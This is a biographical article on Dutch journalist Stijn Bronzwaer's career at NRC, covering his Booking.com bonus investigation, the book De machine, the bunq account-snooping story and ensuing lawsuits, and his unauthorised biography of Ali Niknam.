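# Stijn Bronzwaer's career at the Dutch newspaper NRC

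## From joining NRC in 2007 to deputy editor-in-chief

Stijn Bronzwaer (born 1981) is a Dutch journalist at the national daily newspaper NRC, which he joined in 2007. He ran the paper's media desk and served as deputy editor-in-chief before writing books with his colleagues Joris Kooiman and Merijn Rengers about the hotel-booking site Booking.com and about Ali Niknam, the founder of the online bank bunq. By September 2026 he was head of NRC's investigative desk.

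### The newspaper and its ranks

NRC dates from 1 October 1970, when the Nieuwe Rotterdamse Courant and the Algemeen Handelsblad merged into NRC Handelsblad. A journalist who started out at the Rotterdam paper recalled in *Redactie en directie* that its statutes had guaranteed the newsroom's independence since 1905, and that the editor-in-chief alone decided what went into the paper. *Het succes van een kwaliteitskrant*, a Leiden dissertation on the paper's history, describes the old NRC as living on past glory through the 1960s under an editor-in-chief who held it hostage until his deputy ousted him.

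The modern newsroom is divided into desks, each covering one subject or kind of work and led by a head (*chef*). René Moerland, for example, who became editor-in-chief in 2019, had previously led the foreign, domestic, political and weekend desks, as well as the "middle table" where editors coordinate the day's news, according to *René Moerland nieuwe hoofdredacteur NRC Media* (2019), a report on the Dutch media-news site inct.

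The chief editorship (*hoofdredactie*) ranks above the desks and consists of the editor-in-chief and a few senior colleagues, including deputies. Its members need not have been promoted from a desk. Huijzer (2012) reported in *Hans Nijenhuis treedt terug als directeur/uitgever NRC* that Hans Nijenhuis joined it in 2012 directly from the post of director and publisher.

An editorial council selects NRC's new editor-in-chief, the newsroom nominates that person, the works council advises, and the company's management makes the formal appointment. The editor-in-chief then runs the company jointly with its chief executive. Bronzwaer therefore joined an editorial leadership that worked close to the business side of the paper, under an editor responsible for both the journalism and the business.

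### The media desk and the deputy editorship

Bronzwaer started at NRC in 2007 and was formerly its deputy editor-in-chief and head of its media desk, according to a two-sentence biography by his publisher, Overamstel Uitgevers. The biography appears in *Mid-november 2021* (2021), the publisher's announcement of the Booking.com book.

He was 25 or 26 when he joined. Overamstel lists earlier employers for both of his co-authors, but none for Bronzwaer. Rengers had spent twelve years at de Volkskrant, and Kooiman came from Het Financieele Dagblad. It gives no education for any of the three. NRC may have been Bronzwaer's first job, but a two-sentence blurb is too little evidence to conclude that.

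Overamstel doesn't mention any time on the economics desk or in Brussels, where the European Union makes its rules for technology companies, though either would partly explain what he wrote about later. It introduces the two posts with *onder meer* ("among other things"), so the list is not complete.

As head of the media desk, he would have led its journalists and assigned their work. Judging by its name, the desk covered the media industry. Anyone covering that industry in those years had to deal with internet companies, which were taking readers' time and advertisers' money from newspapers and broadcasters. He may have first dealt with these companies professionally there, but that is a guess based on the desk's name, and his publisher doesn't report it.

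The publisher Overamstel lists Bronzwaer's deputy editorship before his post running the desk, and dates neither. He probably ran the desk first, and Overamstel probably led with the more senior title. The order is uncertain because NRC journalists move between managing and writing in both directions. Moerland, for example, led desks for eight years in all, returned to reporting as European Union correspondent in September 2018, and was the newsroom's choice for editor-in-chief nine months later.

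### Digital change at NRC and two panels in Perugia

Bronzwaer's years at the paper coincided with a long argument over how far it should move from print to digital. Birgit Donker, who became editor-in-chief the year he arrived, favoured a digital strategy. She and the then publisher left in 2010 after a disagreement over how to safeguard journalistic independence. Her successor, Peter Vandermeersch, first tried to raise the print circulation and only later put digital first. Moerland, then still a head of desk, oversaw the 2015 merger of the newsrooms of NRC Handelsblad and its sister paper nrc.next, and the following year helped draw up a new strategy covering both print and digital.

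In May 2020, the number of people with paid digital access to NRC on an average day passed the number entitled to a printed copy (Huijzer, 2020, *NRC heeft meer digitale lezers dan papier-lezers*). NRC's ombudsman, Sjoerd de Jong, attributed this partly to Netflix and Spotify, which had gotten the Dutch used to paying for things online. He also noted that most subscribers combined the two formats, for instance by reading on a screen during the week and on paper on Saturday. The two counts therefore overlap, so the milestone does not mean that most readers had given up print.

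Bronzwaer was deputy editor-in-chief during at least part of this shift. The earliest firm date for him in the post is spring 2019, when he was due to speak at the International Journalism Festival in Perugia, Italy. Seale, in *international journalism festival*, calls it the largest media event in Europe. The festival's *Brochure 2019 ENG* (2019) lists him on two panels, both times as deputy editor-in-chief of NRC, and its *Programme 2019* (2019) confirms the days and times.

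The first panel, "The long road to digital transformation", was scheduled for the evening of Friday 5 April. The other speakers were Swantje Dake, an editor at the Stuttgarter Zeitung and Stuttgarter Nachrichten, and Steffi Dobmeier, a managing editor in the central online newsroom of the German newspaper group Funke. The International Journalism Festival advertised the session by describing digital transformation as "a long and stony path", above all for small and mostly regional media organisations. That description suits the Stuttgart papers better than NRC. Bronzwaer was the only panellist from a national newspaper, and NRC's editors had already been through a change of course.

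The following afternoon, Bronzwaer joined Virginia Alonso, co-editor-in-chief of the Spanish title Público, and Taneth Evans, head of audience development at The Times, for a panel on "How do legacy brands build trust with readers?" Legacy brands are established titles that predate the internet. The organisers described trust as the most important subject in journalism at that moment and a key topic for any older newspaper that wanted to survive.

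A brochure printed before the event is evidence of his rank and the topics the organisers wanted him to discuss, but not of what he argued. The two invitations suggest that digital strategy and relations with readers were part of his job as deputy, or at least that he could speak for NRC on them. Both panels were about technology as a problem for publishers to solve in their own newsrooms, whereas his later reporting covered technology companies from the outside.

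### Leaving the chief editorship

Villamedia, a Dutch trade publication for journalists, reported his departure under the headline "Bronzwaer weg uit hoofdredactie NRC" ("Bronzwaer out of NRC's chief editorship"). It is not clear from the headline whether he chose to leave. He left between the festival in April 2019 and 22 September 2021, when Overamstel described him as a former deputy editor-in-chief.

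NRC also changed editors-in-chief during this period. Vandermeersch had announced that he would step down in September 2019, and the newsroom nominated Moerland to succeed him on 4 June. Neither inct nor Overamstel links Bronzwaer's departure as deputy to this change. New editors-in-chief often want their own deputies, but the dates allow for a departure up to two years after Moerland took over. The festival and Overamstel don't give the date of Bronzwaer's appointment as deputy or a reason for his leaving.

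He stayed at NRC after leaving the chief editorship, and by September 2021 he was writing about technology for the newspaper. The book on Booking.com was published two months later.

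## Technology reporting and the Booking.com investigation

### Back to reporting

Bronzwaer was writing for NRC's economics pages by 4 April 2020. In *Levert de top ook salaris in?*, published in that day's weekend edition, he and the economics columnist Menno Tamminga asked whether the heads of Dutch companies would take a pay cut while the state was spending heavily to save the economy from the Covid-19 crisis (Bronzwaer and Tamminga, 2020).

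The economics desk had put the question to dozens of large companies and some pension funds, and 25 replied. Most thought it was too soon. American and British executives were already giving up part of their pay, including Glenn Fogel, the head of Booking.com. He had told NRC that it was inappropriate to make cuts while earning a large salary yourself. Robert Dur, an economics professor in Rotterdam, told the two reporters that combining state aid with generous bonuses was unthinkable. Just over a year later, NRC reported that Booking.com had both received state aid and paid generous bonuses.

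NRC credited both men as *redacteuren*, an ordinary term for staff journalists, and a deputy editor-in-chief would rarely spend a week surveying companies about pay. Bronzwaer had therefore probably left the chief editorship by then. If so, he left within a year of the Perugia festival.

Bronzwaer had the technology beat by September 2021, but Overamstel Uitgevers doesn't say when he started. Technology reporters often sit on economics desks, so he may already have had the beat in April 2020. He first covered his first big technology subject as a story about jobs and public money.

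### An e-mail from Booking.com staff

Booking.com started in 1996 as the idea of Geert-Jan Bruinsma, a recent graduate of the University of Twente, and his former internship supervisor. It grew into the world's largest hotel-booking site under an American parent company, then called Priceline and now Booking Holdings. According to *De machine*, a book about the company by Bronzwaer, Kooiman and Rengers (2021), the parent made a profit of more than $1.4 billion on revenue of $5.2 billion in 2012, mostly thanks to the Amsterdam business. By 2019 the parent's annual profit was almost $5 billion.

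Few people in the Netherlands had noticed how large Booking.com was. Gillian Tans, who ran the company from 2016 to 2019, once asked a group of Dutch MPs how many people it employed in Amsterdam. They guessed 25, but it employed several thousand. The three journalists admit that they wouldn't have known either, although they could see the head office from the roof of their newsroom. They write that they had focused on the companies that sought the most attention and had overlooked a large, quieter one nearby.

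Their investigation began when two Booking.com employees e-mailed NRC on 13 April 2020, asking to talk. They wrote that colleagues were losing their jobs, or that the company was making their work needlessly difficult, hoping they would leave. Most of these colleagues were foreigners who did not know Dutch employment law well, which made them vulnerable.

During those conversations, Booking.com announced that it was accepting Covid aid from the Dutch government. It was one of the first large companies in the country to say so publicly, and it hoped the announcement would calm its staff and make negotiations with them easier. The public was furious because the company had made billions the year before.

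In mid-May NRC ran a long profile headlined "Booking is uitgefeest" ("The party's over at Booking"). Bronzwaer and his two colleagues date it to Saturday 15 May 2020, but that day was a Friday, so either the weekday or the date is wrong. For the profile, they analysed the company's figures, interviewed Fogel and spoke to current and former employees. It is the earliest piece the three describe as joint work. They announced a book in August and later reported together on bunq.

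### The bonuses and the repayment

The aid came from the NOW, a scheme in which the state paid part of employers' wage bills so that they would keep their staff. Booking.com received €65 million for the first three months of the pandemic, according to DutchNews.nl's *Booking.com to pay back €65m in Covid support following bonus outcry* (2021). A day earlier, the same site had put the figure at €69 million in *No legal grounds to claw back Booking.com cash* (2021).

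On 27 May 2021 NRC published "Booking paste bonusregels aan voor miljoenenbeloning top" ("Booking changed bonus rules to pay its top executives millions"). NL Times' *Booking.com gives €28m in bonuses to three top execs* (2021) summarised the findings in English the next day. Booking Holdings' three top executives, all American, had received a total of more than €28 million for 2020. Nearly €20 million went to the chief financial officer, David Goulden, mostly in shares. Fogel received €5.8 million and Peter Millones, the company's top lawyer, €2.8 million. The company had also taken about €35 million in state aid from other countries, borrowed more than €3 billion and cut thousands of jobs.

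In a normal year, the executives receive most of their pay in performance share units, which turn into shares after three years if the company meets its financial targets. With travel at a standstill, those targets were out of reach. Booking Holdings (2021) told its shareholders that the 2018 and 2019 awards had lost value and that it could not set sensible three-year goals during a pandemic. It therefore gave Fogel $7 million and Millones $2.25 million in restricted stock units, in each case half the value of the executive's 2019 performance award. Such units generally depend on staying with the company rather than on hitting targets. Goulden received new performance shares with a nominal value of $17 million, of which $10 million was mainly meant to keep him at the company.

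News reports often called the whole €28 million a bonus, but it was the three executives' total pay. Fogel gave up his salary from March 2020 and took no annual bonus. The company also pointed out that the large awards would only pay out in the future, according to the Curaçao Chronicle. These are fairly weak defences, because the three would have had almost no claim to share awards for 2020 under the old rules, and the company rewrote those rules in a year when its workforce shrank by 23%.

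Booking Holdings had disclosed the awards itself, in documents for its shareholders' meeting on 3 June. NRC connected the American pay disclosure to the Dutch subsidy and added information from people involved, including that employees in Amsterdam had received on average 80% of their maximum bonus, which is typically about 15% of a year's salary.

Parliament took up the story within a week. On 2 June, Van Kent, Aartsen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Motie van het lid Van Kent c.s.* that the House call on Booking.com to repay at least the amount of the bonuses. Fifteen members signed the motion, from the Socialist Party to the governing liberal VVD. Wouter Koolmees, the minister of social affairs, replied that he could not legally force the company to pay and could only make a moral appeal.

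Koolmees explained why in *Vragen van de leden Heinen en Aartsen* (Heinen, Aartsen and Koolmees, 2021), his written answers to two VVD members who had cited NRC's article. The ministry and the benefits agency UWV had designed and launched the NOW in three weeks. To get money to employers quickly, they had kept only the conditions they considered essential. The first round had no general ban on bonuses, but from the second round onwards, companies receiving more than about €100,000 could not pay them. Koolmees called it indefensible to take the aid and pay bonuses to directors, but added that "my personal norms are not the same as the legal norms".

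On Friday 4 June, eight days after NRC's article, Booking.com said it would repay all of the aid. If the bonuses are put at €28 million, this was more than twice the minimum the motion had asked for. The company said repayment had always been an option for calmer times, but that it had also followed the debate of the past few days closely and took it "extremely seriously". Given that statement and the timing, the article almost certainly led to the repayment. The article had less effect on the rules. The government tightened the bonus conditions for the fourth round of aid, but in response to a parliamentary motion of 24 March, two months before NRC's story.

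Rengers, Bronzwaer and Kooiman (2021) reported the repayment in NRC the same day, in *Booking betaalt staatssteun terug na commotie om bonussen*. The Dutch-Flemish association of investigative journalists, VVOJ, credits all three with uncovering the bonuses.

### *De machine*

Lebowski, an Overamstel imprint, published *De machine. In de ban van Booking.com* on 11 November 2021, with support from a Dutch fund for special journalistic projects. Each of its six parts is named after a leading figure in the company, from Bruinsma to Fogel.

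Between August 2020 and September 2021, the three authors spoke to more than 300 people with direct knowledge of the company, nearly all of them more than once. They also obtained old mailboxes, internal presentations, legal documents and dozens of recordings of closed meetings. Many of the interviews were off the record, and the authors promised not to quote those sources, so readers cannot check some of the book's claims. The authors, however, had many sources and documents to check them against.

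Bronzwaer, Kooiman and Rengers write as "we" throughout the foreword and don't say who did what. Kooiman was a financial journalist, and Rengers was an investigative reporter who had twice won the Tegel, a Dutch journalism prize. Bronzwaer may have taken the lead on the technology, but this is a guess based on their job descriptions.

The "machine" of the title is partly software called The Experiment Tool. Bronzwaer and colleagues describe it as one of the company's best-kept secrets and credit it with generating billions every year. Online experiments usually work by showing visitors different versions of a page and keeping the one that leads to more sales. A small improvement is worth a lot on a site with so many customers. Bronzwaer and colleagues contrast Booking.com with Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, which try to hold people's attention for as long as possible. One early employee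 told them that Booking.com's customers were supposed to book and then clear off.

The machine also refers to the organisation, which Bronzwaer and his co-authors believe divided and exhausted its employees. They open with a staff party in Amsterdam in December 2012, for which the company flew in employees from around the world. Nearly 4,000 people dressed in white, and each went home with an iPad mini and a €500 voucher for hotel stays. They contrast the party with the company's "unimaginably amateurish" handling of staff problems and the fear former and current employees had of talking to them. Almost everyone they interviewed called Booking.com a winner but also described a sense of loss. They argue that the pandemic exposed problems that were already years old.

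Several of the people who built the company refused to take part, including Bruinsma and Kees Koolen, who was chief executive from 2008 to 2011. The reporters had interviewed Koolen for the profile in May 2020. On the morning it appeared, he messaged one of them to say that he recognised nothing in its picture of the company's culture. He was also angry that NRC had listed him as having cooperated, because he did not consider giving an interview to be cooperation. He later told the authors that the book was bound to fail because he and a group of confidants had agreed to keep silent.

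These refusals matter most for the early history. In an interview with the regional newspaper Tubantia, Bruinsma stressed his own part in inventing Booking.com and did not name Jan Willem Smeenk, his former internship supervisor. The book gives Smeenk a much larger role. Over dinner in 1996, he suggests combining the internet with hotel reservations, and he arranges the first meeting with a hotel chain. Smeenk talked to the authors and Bruinsma did not, so some of this may be Smeenk's version of events. But the authors quote an e-mail about the plan that Bruinsma sent Smeenk the morning after that meeting, which is good evidence that Smeenk was involved from the start.

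Booking.com did not actively cooperate either, but it answered questions about some incidents and facts, and dozens of its employees spoke to the authors on background. According to the authors, Fogel usually responds to critical press by reminding staff of *Rashomon*, the 1950 Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of a killing, and telling them that an article is only one point of view. The authors reply in the foreword that interpreting the company's history isn't only up to chief executives.

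The book won De Loep, the VVOJ's prize for Dutch and Flemish investigative journalism, in the category for work that draws attention to a development in society. It beat a podcast by the public broadcaster NOS on match-fixing and a series in the newspaper Trouw on the decline of the Catholic Church. In VVOJ's *Juryrapport 2021* (2021), the jury called the book "oral history at its best" and admired how close the authors had come to events despite the refusals. It also singled out their reporting on how American intelligence services broke into Booking.com's computer systems.

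The jury's chair used the repayment, which the report puts at €64 million, to defend the cost of investigative journalism, saying the money would easily have paid for the work of every nominee of the past five years. The argument suited an audience of investigative journalists, but it leaves out the investigations that recover no money. Still, a newspaper article rarely leads to the return of such a large sum to the treasury within days.

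The book was shortlisted for the Brusseprijs, a Dutch award for journalistic books (Lebowski Publishers, *De Machine*). An English e-book followed on 29 April 2022 (Lebowski Publishers, *The Machine*, 2022), and the publisher sold the Spanish translation rights (Overamstel Uitgevers, *Spanish translation rights The Machine sold*).

### Other bylines, and the question of AI

Bronzwaer kept writing on his own while the book was in production. On 24 September 2021 NRC published his interview with the entrepreneur Stijn Koster, headlined with Koster's advice, *Als je gaat ondernemen, begin dan zo jong mogelijk* ("If you're going to start a business, start as young as possible"). Most of Bronzwaer's other work in these years was also about companies and the people who run them.

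Journa's online index *Stijn Bronzwaer* lists 351 of his articles, including pieces for NRC as late as October 2025. Some of the articles also appeared in the Flemish newspaper De Standaard and in Dutch regional papers.

Neither the articles described here nor the Booking.com investigation is about artificial intelligence. The Experiment Tool was software for running tests on a website. Bronzwaer may well have covered AI in others of his hundreds of articles, since a technology reporter could hardly have avoided it after 2022, but his work on Booking.com doesn't show what he thinks about AI or its risks.

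In the foreword to *De machine*, Bronzwaer and his two co-authors write that big money, relentless digital technology and "our own inattention" have permanently changed society over 25 years. They also criticise themselves, as journalists who booked their own holidays and work trips through Booking.com without wondering much about the company behind it.

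## The bunq investigation, the Niknam biography and the investigative desk

### An interview in June 2023

After *De machine*, Bronzwaer, Kooiman and Rengers turned to the Dutch technology entrepreneur Ali Niknam (born 1981), who founded the web-hosting company TransIP, The Datacenter Group and the online bank bunq. Each of the three companies is valued at more than a billion dollars. bunq has its head office in Amsterdam. The business magazine Quote put Niknam's fortune at €2.5 billion in 2025.

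Like the Booking.com investigation, the work began with tips, which Bronzwaer, Kooiman and Rengers describe in their biography *Ali Niknam* (2026). One former employee told them that Niknam was a ruthless micromanager with no interest in people or customers, and that he outdid Elon Musk in belittling and swearing at his staff. Before meeting Niknam, the reporters spoke to fifteen current and former employees. Some were fans, while others looked back on their time at bunq with anger and sadness.

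They met Niknam at bunq's head office in June 2023. He talked for an hour and a half about the bank, his unorthodox management style and his ambitions in the United States. NRC published the interview, which drew a large response from readers. Many admired his decisiveness, but his behaviour at work also raised the question of whether a founder has to lead this way to succeed.

It was the reporters' only serious meeting with Niknam. The interview brought in new tips, which were more serious because they concerned the bank's customers. Callers posing as bunq employees were tricking customers out of strikingly large amounts of savings, and real employees were secretly looking into the accounts of customers and colleagues, which bunq did not check for. When the reporters asked Niknam about this in the first half of 2024, he refused to answer. "We had become opponents", they write.

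Fraud of the first kind also occurred at other banks. The Dutch banking association counted as many as 10,000 cases nationwide in 2023, according to the technology news site Silicon Canals. By early summer 2024, many media outlets were questioning bunq's security and customer service, and the bank had announced security changes.

### Employees looking into accounts

On 26 June 2024 NRC published "Bunq-werknemers keken stiekem in klantrekeningen: 'Het was te verleidelijk'" ("Bunq employees secretly looked into customer accounts: 'It was too tempting'"), by Bronzwaer and Rengers. Four anonymous former employees told them that staff could open customers' accounts without the bank stepping in. Some admitted that they had checked what colleagues earned and looked up friends, dates and ex-lovers.

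The reporters also quoted employees' messages about privacy concerns from a general channel on Slack, bunq's internal chat system. These messages made the article much stronger than four anonymous accounts would have, because employees had written them before NRC published anything. They also gave bunq its main grounds for going to court.

Two days later Tom van der Lee, an MP for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, sent the finance minister twelve questions about the article. The full exchange is in Van der Lee and Heinen (2024), *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee*. Van der Lee asked whether the minister recognised the description of a bank where snooping was widespread and its leaders had ignored warnings. He also asked what the minister thought of the fact that the bank had known about the problem since 2022 and had not monitored who viewed customer data, even though it could have.

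The minister, Eelco Heinen, had questioned the government about NRC's Booking.com story as an MP in 2021. He replied on 29 August that he could not discuss individual cases and that it was up to the independent supervisor to judge whether a bank met its obligations. He wrote that banks in general must have security systems that prevent such breaches, and that their employees should not be able to view customer data without good reason. He expected bunq to investigate the matter fully.

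Van der Lee had also asked about the remedies in NRC's article, such as logging what employees look at and minimizing both how many of them have access to data and how much they can see. Heinen saw no reason for additional measures. He argued that the law was clear and that the central bank and the data protection authority had enough power to enforce it. He also declined to investigate whether other banks had the same problem. The disciplinary body for bankers was already handling a few snooping cases a year and imposing penalties such as professional bans.

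The article therefore had much less political effect than the Booking.com bonus story, which ended with the company repaying €65 million. It did have some effect on the authorities. The disciplinary body asked bunq for an explanation, the central bank was in contact with bunq, and bunq reported a possible data breach to the data protection authority. bunq also told the ministry that it was taking the problem seriously.

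It is less clear how unusual bunq was. Dirk Schoenmaker, a professor at the Rotterdam School of Management (RSM), called the standard on looking into accounts "very clear" in RSM's *Bunq employees secretly looked into customer accounts*. But that article's headline also included the quotation "This unfortunately happens at all banks". The more damaging part of NRC's story was the claim that bunq could have monitored its staff but didn't.

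### bunq takes NRC to court

bunq announced on Monday 1 July, five days after the article, that it had started summary proceedings against NRC. This is a fast civil procedure in which a judge gives a provisional ruling. Niknam wrote on LinkedIn that the press often criticised his bank on the basis of facts that were wrong or taken out of context.

Niknam complained mainly that NRC had printed the usernames of people taking part in the Slack conversation, which he called "a new low" in its coverage. He said bunq had contacted the paper immediately and repeatedly but still had no substantive response days later. NRC removed the usernames at bunq's request. Melle Garschagen, who by then was deputy editor-in-chief, as Bronzwaer had been, said the paper had heard that the people concerned objected and had weighed their criticism. He defended the reporting itself as socially relevant.

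bunq demanded a rectification, partly because it believed that NRC had been wrong to quote internal communication. On 23 July 2024 the Amsterdam judge rejected all of its claims. The court's statement, which Silicon Canals quoted, was that the use of internal messages was not unlawful in this case and that NRC did not have to rectify anything. The judge also found that the reporters had investigated the snooping properly and had given bunq a chance to respond. bunq had to pay NRC's legal costs, which the court put at €1,795, plus a small sum for costs after the judgment.

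Bronzwaer called the ruling "a victory for investigative journalism". He said that the article contained no factual inaccuracies and that the judge had not accepted bunq's complaint about a sensational style.

bunq lost on everything it had asked the court to order, but Niknam also claimed "a major victory". The judge had remarked that NRC could have made its point without the names, and Niknam took this as support for employees' freedom to share their thoughts safely. He was right that the judge had criticized NRC, and the paper had more or less conceded the point by removing the usernames, but the criticism did not make the article unlawful.

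### The search for NRC's sources

bunq then went after the people it thought had talked to the newspaper. It used the preliminary witness hearing, a procedure for questioning witnesses under oath before a possible lawsuit. Bronzwaer and colleagues write that Niknam went to court three times, each time in vain, for permission to question former employees about possible contacts with journalists.

Two of these attempts failed on 18 December 2025, when the Amsterdam District Court rejected bunq's requests to question two former employees, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Court* (2026), an article on a Dutch privacy-law site. bunq suspected both of having spoken to NRC and wanted to ask them about unauthorised access to accounts and leaks of confidential information.

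The court found that bunq had not shown a sufficient interest in getting answers about snooping. bunq said at the hearing that it no longer suspected one of the two of looking into accounts, and it did not adequately explain what the other could add. bunq also had too little to support its suspicion that they had leaked anything. It wanted them to talk about other current or former employees who might have shared confidential information, but did not make clear what information it meant. The court called this a "fishing expedition", for which the procedure is not intended.

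Three months earlier, on 1 September 2025, the Gelderland District Court had allowed bunq to question a cybersecurity expert who had said in the NRC article that the bank was ignoring fundamental principles of security and privacy. The expert was an outside commentator, not a former employee, so this case does not fit the authors' description of the three failed requests. Either the third failed request was a separate one, and bunq won a request that the authors don't mention in their foreword, or the authors were counting the expert's case and a higher court later reversed the decision.

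In the Amsterdam cases, NRC argued that bunq was bringing a SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation"), a case intended to discourage criticism rather than to win a legal claim. The paper said bunq's pursuit of alleged sources was making people afraid to cooperate with critical reporting. The court did not rule on this.

bunq did have a legitimate reason to investigate. A bank must protect its customers' data, and the finance minister had said that he expected it to find out what had happened. But that reason hardly explains why it wanted to question someone it no longer suspected of snooping. The requests look more like a search for the newspaper's sources, although this is not enough to establish that bunq's aim was to intimidate.

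Jasmijn de Zeeuw of the press freedom organisation Free Press Unlimited wrote that Dutch media increasingly face legal action intended to uncover their sources, and that the pressure sometimes shifts to the sources themselves or to the experts they quote. Sources then often withdraw before publication. In November 2026, the investigative news site Follow the Money published an article about Niknam's lawyer, Christiaan Alberdingk Thijm. According to the summary in Drimble's *Deze advocaat maakte namens techmiljardair Ali Niknam fanatiek jacht op media* (2026), the article reported that he had tried to find out who was giving NRC information about bunq, and had gone "very far" in doing so.

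### Writing a biography against its subject's wishes

Bronzwaer, Kooiman and Rengers told Niknam at the end of November 2024 that they were writing a book about him and his companies. He had stopped cooperating with them months earlier and did not change his mind, although they approached him directly and through spokespeople, intermediaries and his right-hand woman, Bianca Zwart.

Niknam replied that he did not trust them to write a fair and balanced book. He said they were not sincerely interested in him and were out for character assassination and commercial success at his expense. He would consider cooperating only if they promised not to use "confidential information" such as internal chats and reports. The authors called this demand ludicrous. They write that they used the material to show the inside of his companies "and not only the glossy exterior".

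Bronzwaer and his colleagues say Niknam then tried to stop others from talking. He asked people close to him not to speak to them, reminded current and former staff of their confidentiality agreements, and wrote to employees that he would punish anyone he caught. His lawyers sent letters that the journalists describe as intimidating, and he hired a detective agency to find out whether employees had shared information. This account comes from journalists whose newspaper was in litigation with Niknam, but the court cases support part of it.

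They still spoke to more than two hundred people over about a year and a half, many of them more than once. Their sources included childhood friends, teachers, neighbours, customers, regulators, business partners and members of his companies' supervisory boards. Many former employees had signed confidentiality agreements and spoke only on condition of anonymity. As with *De machine*, readers have to trust the authors' judgment of these sources. According to the three authors, people often expressed admiration and criticism in the same conversation.

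Niknam's father spoke at length for the book, in which he tells his own story for the first time. He and his son have not spoken for 25 years. Niknam's mother and younger brother declined to answer questions, and the book omits their names at their request. The brother did correct one claim from the 2023 NRC interview, in which Niknam said he had once fired his brother from TransIP. The brother says that his contract ended and that he turned down a permanent one.

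The documents came from TransIP and bunq and included chats, photos, videos, e-mails and internal reports. The biography also draws on the land registry, annual reports, Niknam's many interviews and the two books he had published with a ghostwriter. More material came from his lawsuits, in which the parties exchanged internal bunq documents, including a police report about a burglary at bunq's office.

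At secondary school, Niknam set up a website called Yippie.nl. Old versions were easy to find in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. In late 2025 "the previous owner" asked the archive to remove them, and it did, but the authors had already taken screenshots.

On 6 March 2026 they sent Niknam a list of more than two hundred questions and findings and gave him four weeks to reply. He answered that he could not respond meaningfully without context or access to the passages, and that the list was probably an attempt to get a new interview out of him. He offered a statement of about 600 words if they promised to print it in full. They wanted to read it first, and he withdrew the offer.

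He had a point about context, since an accurate finding can still appear in an unfair passage. But many factual questions can be answered without seeing the manuscript, and four weeks was a reasonable time for someone with a staff and lawyers. The authors also had good reason not to promise to print a statement they had not seen.

They refused to let Niknam read the manuscript because they thought he would probably pressure sources to withdraw. They felt this was confirmed when he thought he recognised an old friend as a source from their questions and sent a lawyer after that friend. After a former chairman of bunq's supervisory board politely told the bank that he had spoken to the authors, its lawyers threatened to sue him and demanded a recording of the conversation.

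Niknam's charge about profit is harder to dismiss than his charge of character assassination. Lebowski had published *De machine*, but NRC published this book itself, so the newspaper he had taken to court was now selling his life story. That gave NRC a financial and a legal interest in the subject. It does not make the book unfair, and the authors disclose the lawsuits in the foreword. The number of people they interviewed, including admirers, also counts against the idea that they only wanted to damage him. But they were not neutral observers by then, and their account of the conflict with him should be read with that in mind.

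They end the foreword with a broader argument about technology entrepreneurs. They call Niknam the Dutch equivalent of Musk, Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg, and write that many people in the Netherlands consider him the kind of entrepreneur the country needs to become less dependent on American technology. Bronzwaer and his colleagues argue that such men now help decide what the future economy and society will look like, often without anyone contradicting them, and that their achievements deserve admiration but also a response. This is one of the clearest statements of why they write about the industry, and it focuses on the power of founders more than on any particular technology.

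### Publication and first reactions

*Ali Niknam. De eenzame strijd van een techmiljardair* ("The lonely struggle of a tech billionaire") came out on 22 September 2026 as a paperback, e-book and audiobook. According to its description, the audiobook is an "unauthorised" life story of a man for whom everything is a struggle, and explores what made him so successful and what was sacrificed for it.

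Coverage had begun four days earlier with a story about bunq and its much larger competitor ING. According to Drimble's *Brutaal en nietsontziend* (2026), Niknam had snatched the name of bunq's new chatbot from ING in 2023. The piece attributed his success to genius, audacity and a ruthless management style.

A second article, which appeared on publication day, had a headline about whether Niknam's leadership was bunq's strength or its weakness. It opened with "robospeak", the format bunq employees have to use for internal messages. According to Drimble's *Geniaal, maar solistisch en keihard* (2026), every message starts with an exact time and place, so five in the afternoon on 1 July 2016 in Amsterdam becomes "20160701 1700 AMS". The format fits Niknam's motto, which his biographers give as "script all the things", or automate as much as possible.

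Both pieces present Niknam as brilliant and hard on people, much as the authors do. They are early press coverage and don't independently test the book's claims.

NRC had continued to cover the bank while the three were working on the book. In December 2024 it reported on bunq's habit of contacting its online critics directly, according to DutchNews' *Online bank Bunq contacts social media critics directly* (2024). Pieter Wolters, a privacy specialist at Radboud University, told the paper that bunq could use customer data under certain conditions, but had to weigh its own interests against those of the customers. One anonymous Reddit user said that an employee had threatened to end the bank's relationship with him unless he treated its staff with more respect. Bronzwaer may not have worked on that story.

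### Head of the investigative desk

A week after the book came out, Villamedia published an interview with Bronzwaer in a series on how journalists reflect on their own work. *Stijn Bronzwaer over zelfreflectie en de Ali Niknam-biografie* (Leclaire, 2026) introduced him as head of NRC's investigative desk, which conducts long investigations based on documents and confidential sources.

He became head of the investigative desk between September 2021, when his publisher described him as a technology writer, and 29 September 2026, the date of the interview. In its reports on the 2024 lawsuit, Silicon Canals gave a title for Garschagen but not for Bronzwaer, which is weak evidence that he was not yet head of the desk. The job returned him to management after several years of reporting, though he continued to write. It suited his experience, since his work on Booking.com and bunq had relied on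 the kind of sources in which the desk specialises.

The interview was about the dilemmas of writing an unauthorised biography. "We question each other constantly, all day long", Bronzwaer told Leclaire. He also said a whole team had looked over the work as it progressed.

Having three authors check one another is a safeguard, but a limited one when they have worked together for six years and have the same opponent in court. A wider team helps more, particularly if some of its members don't report to Bronzwaer. The 2024 article shows why this matters, because NRC removed the usernames from it only after publication, when the people concerned had objected.
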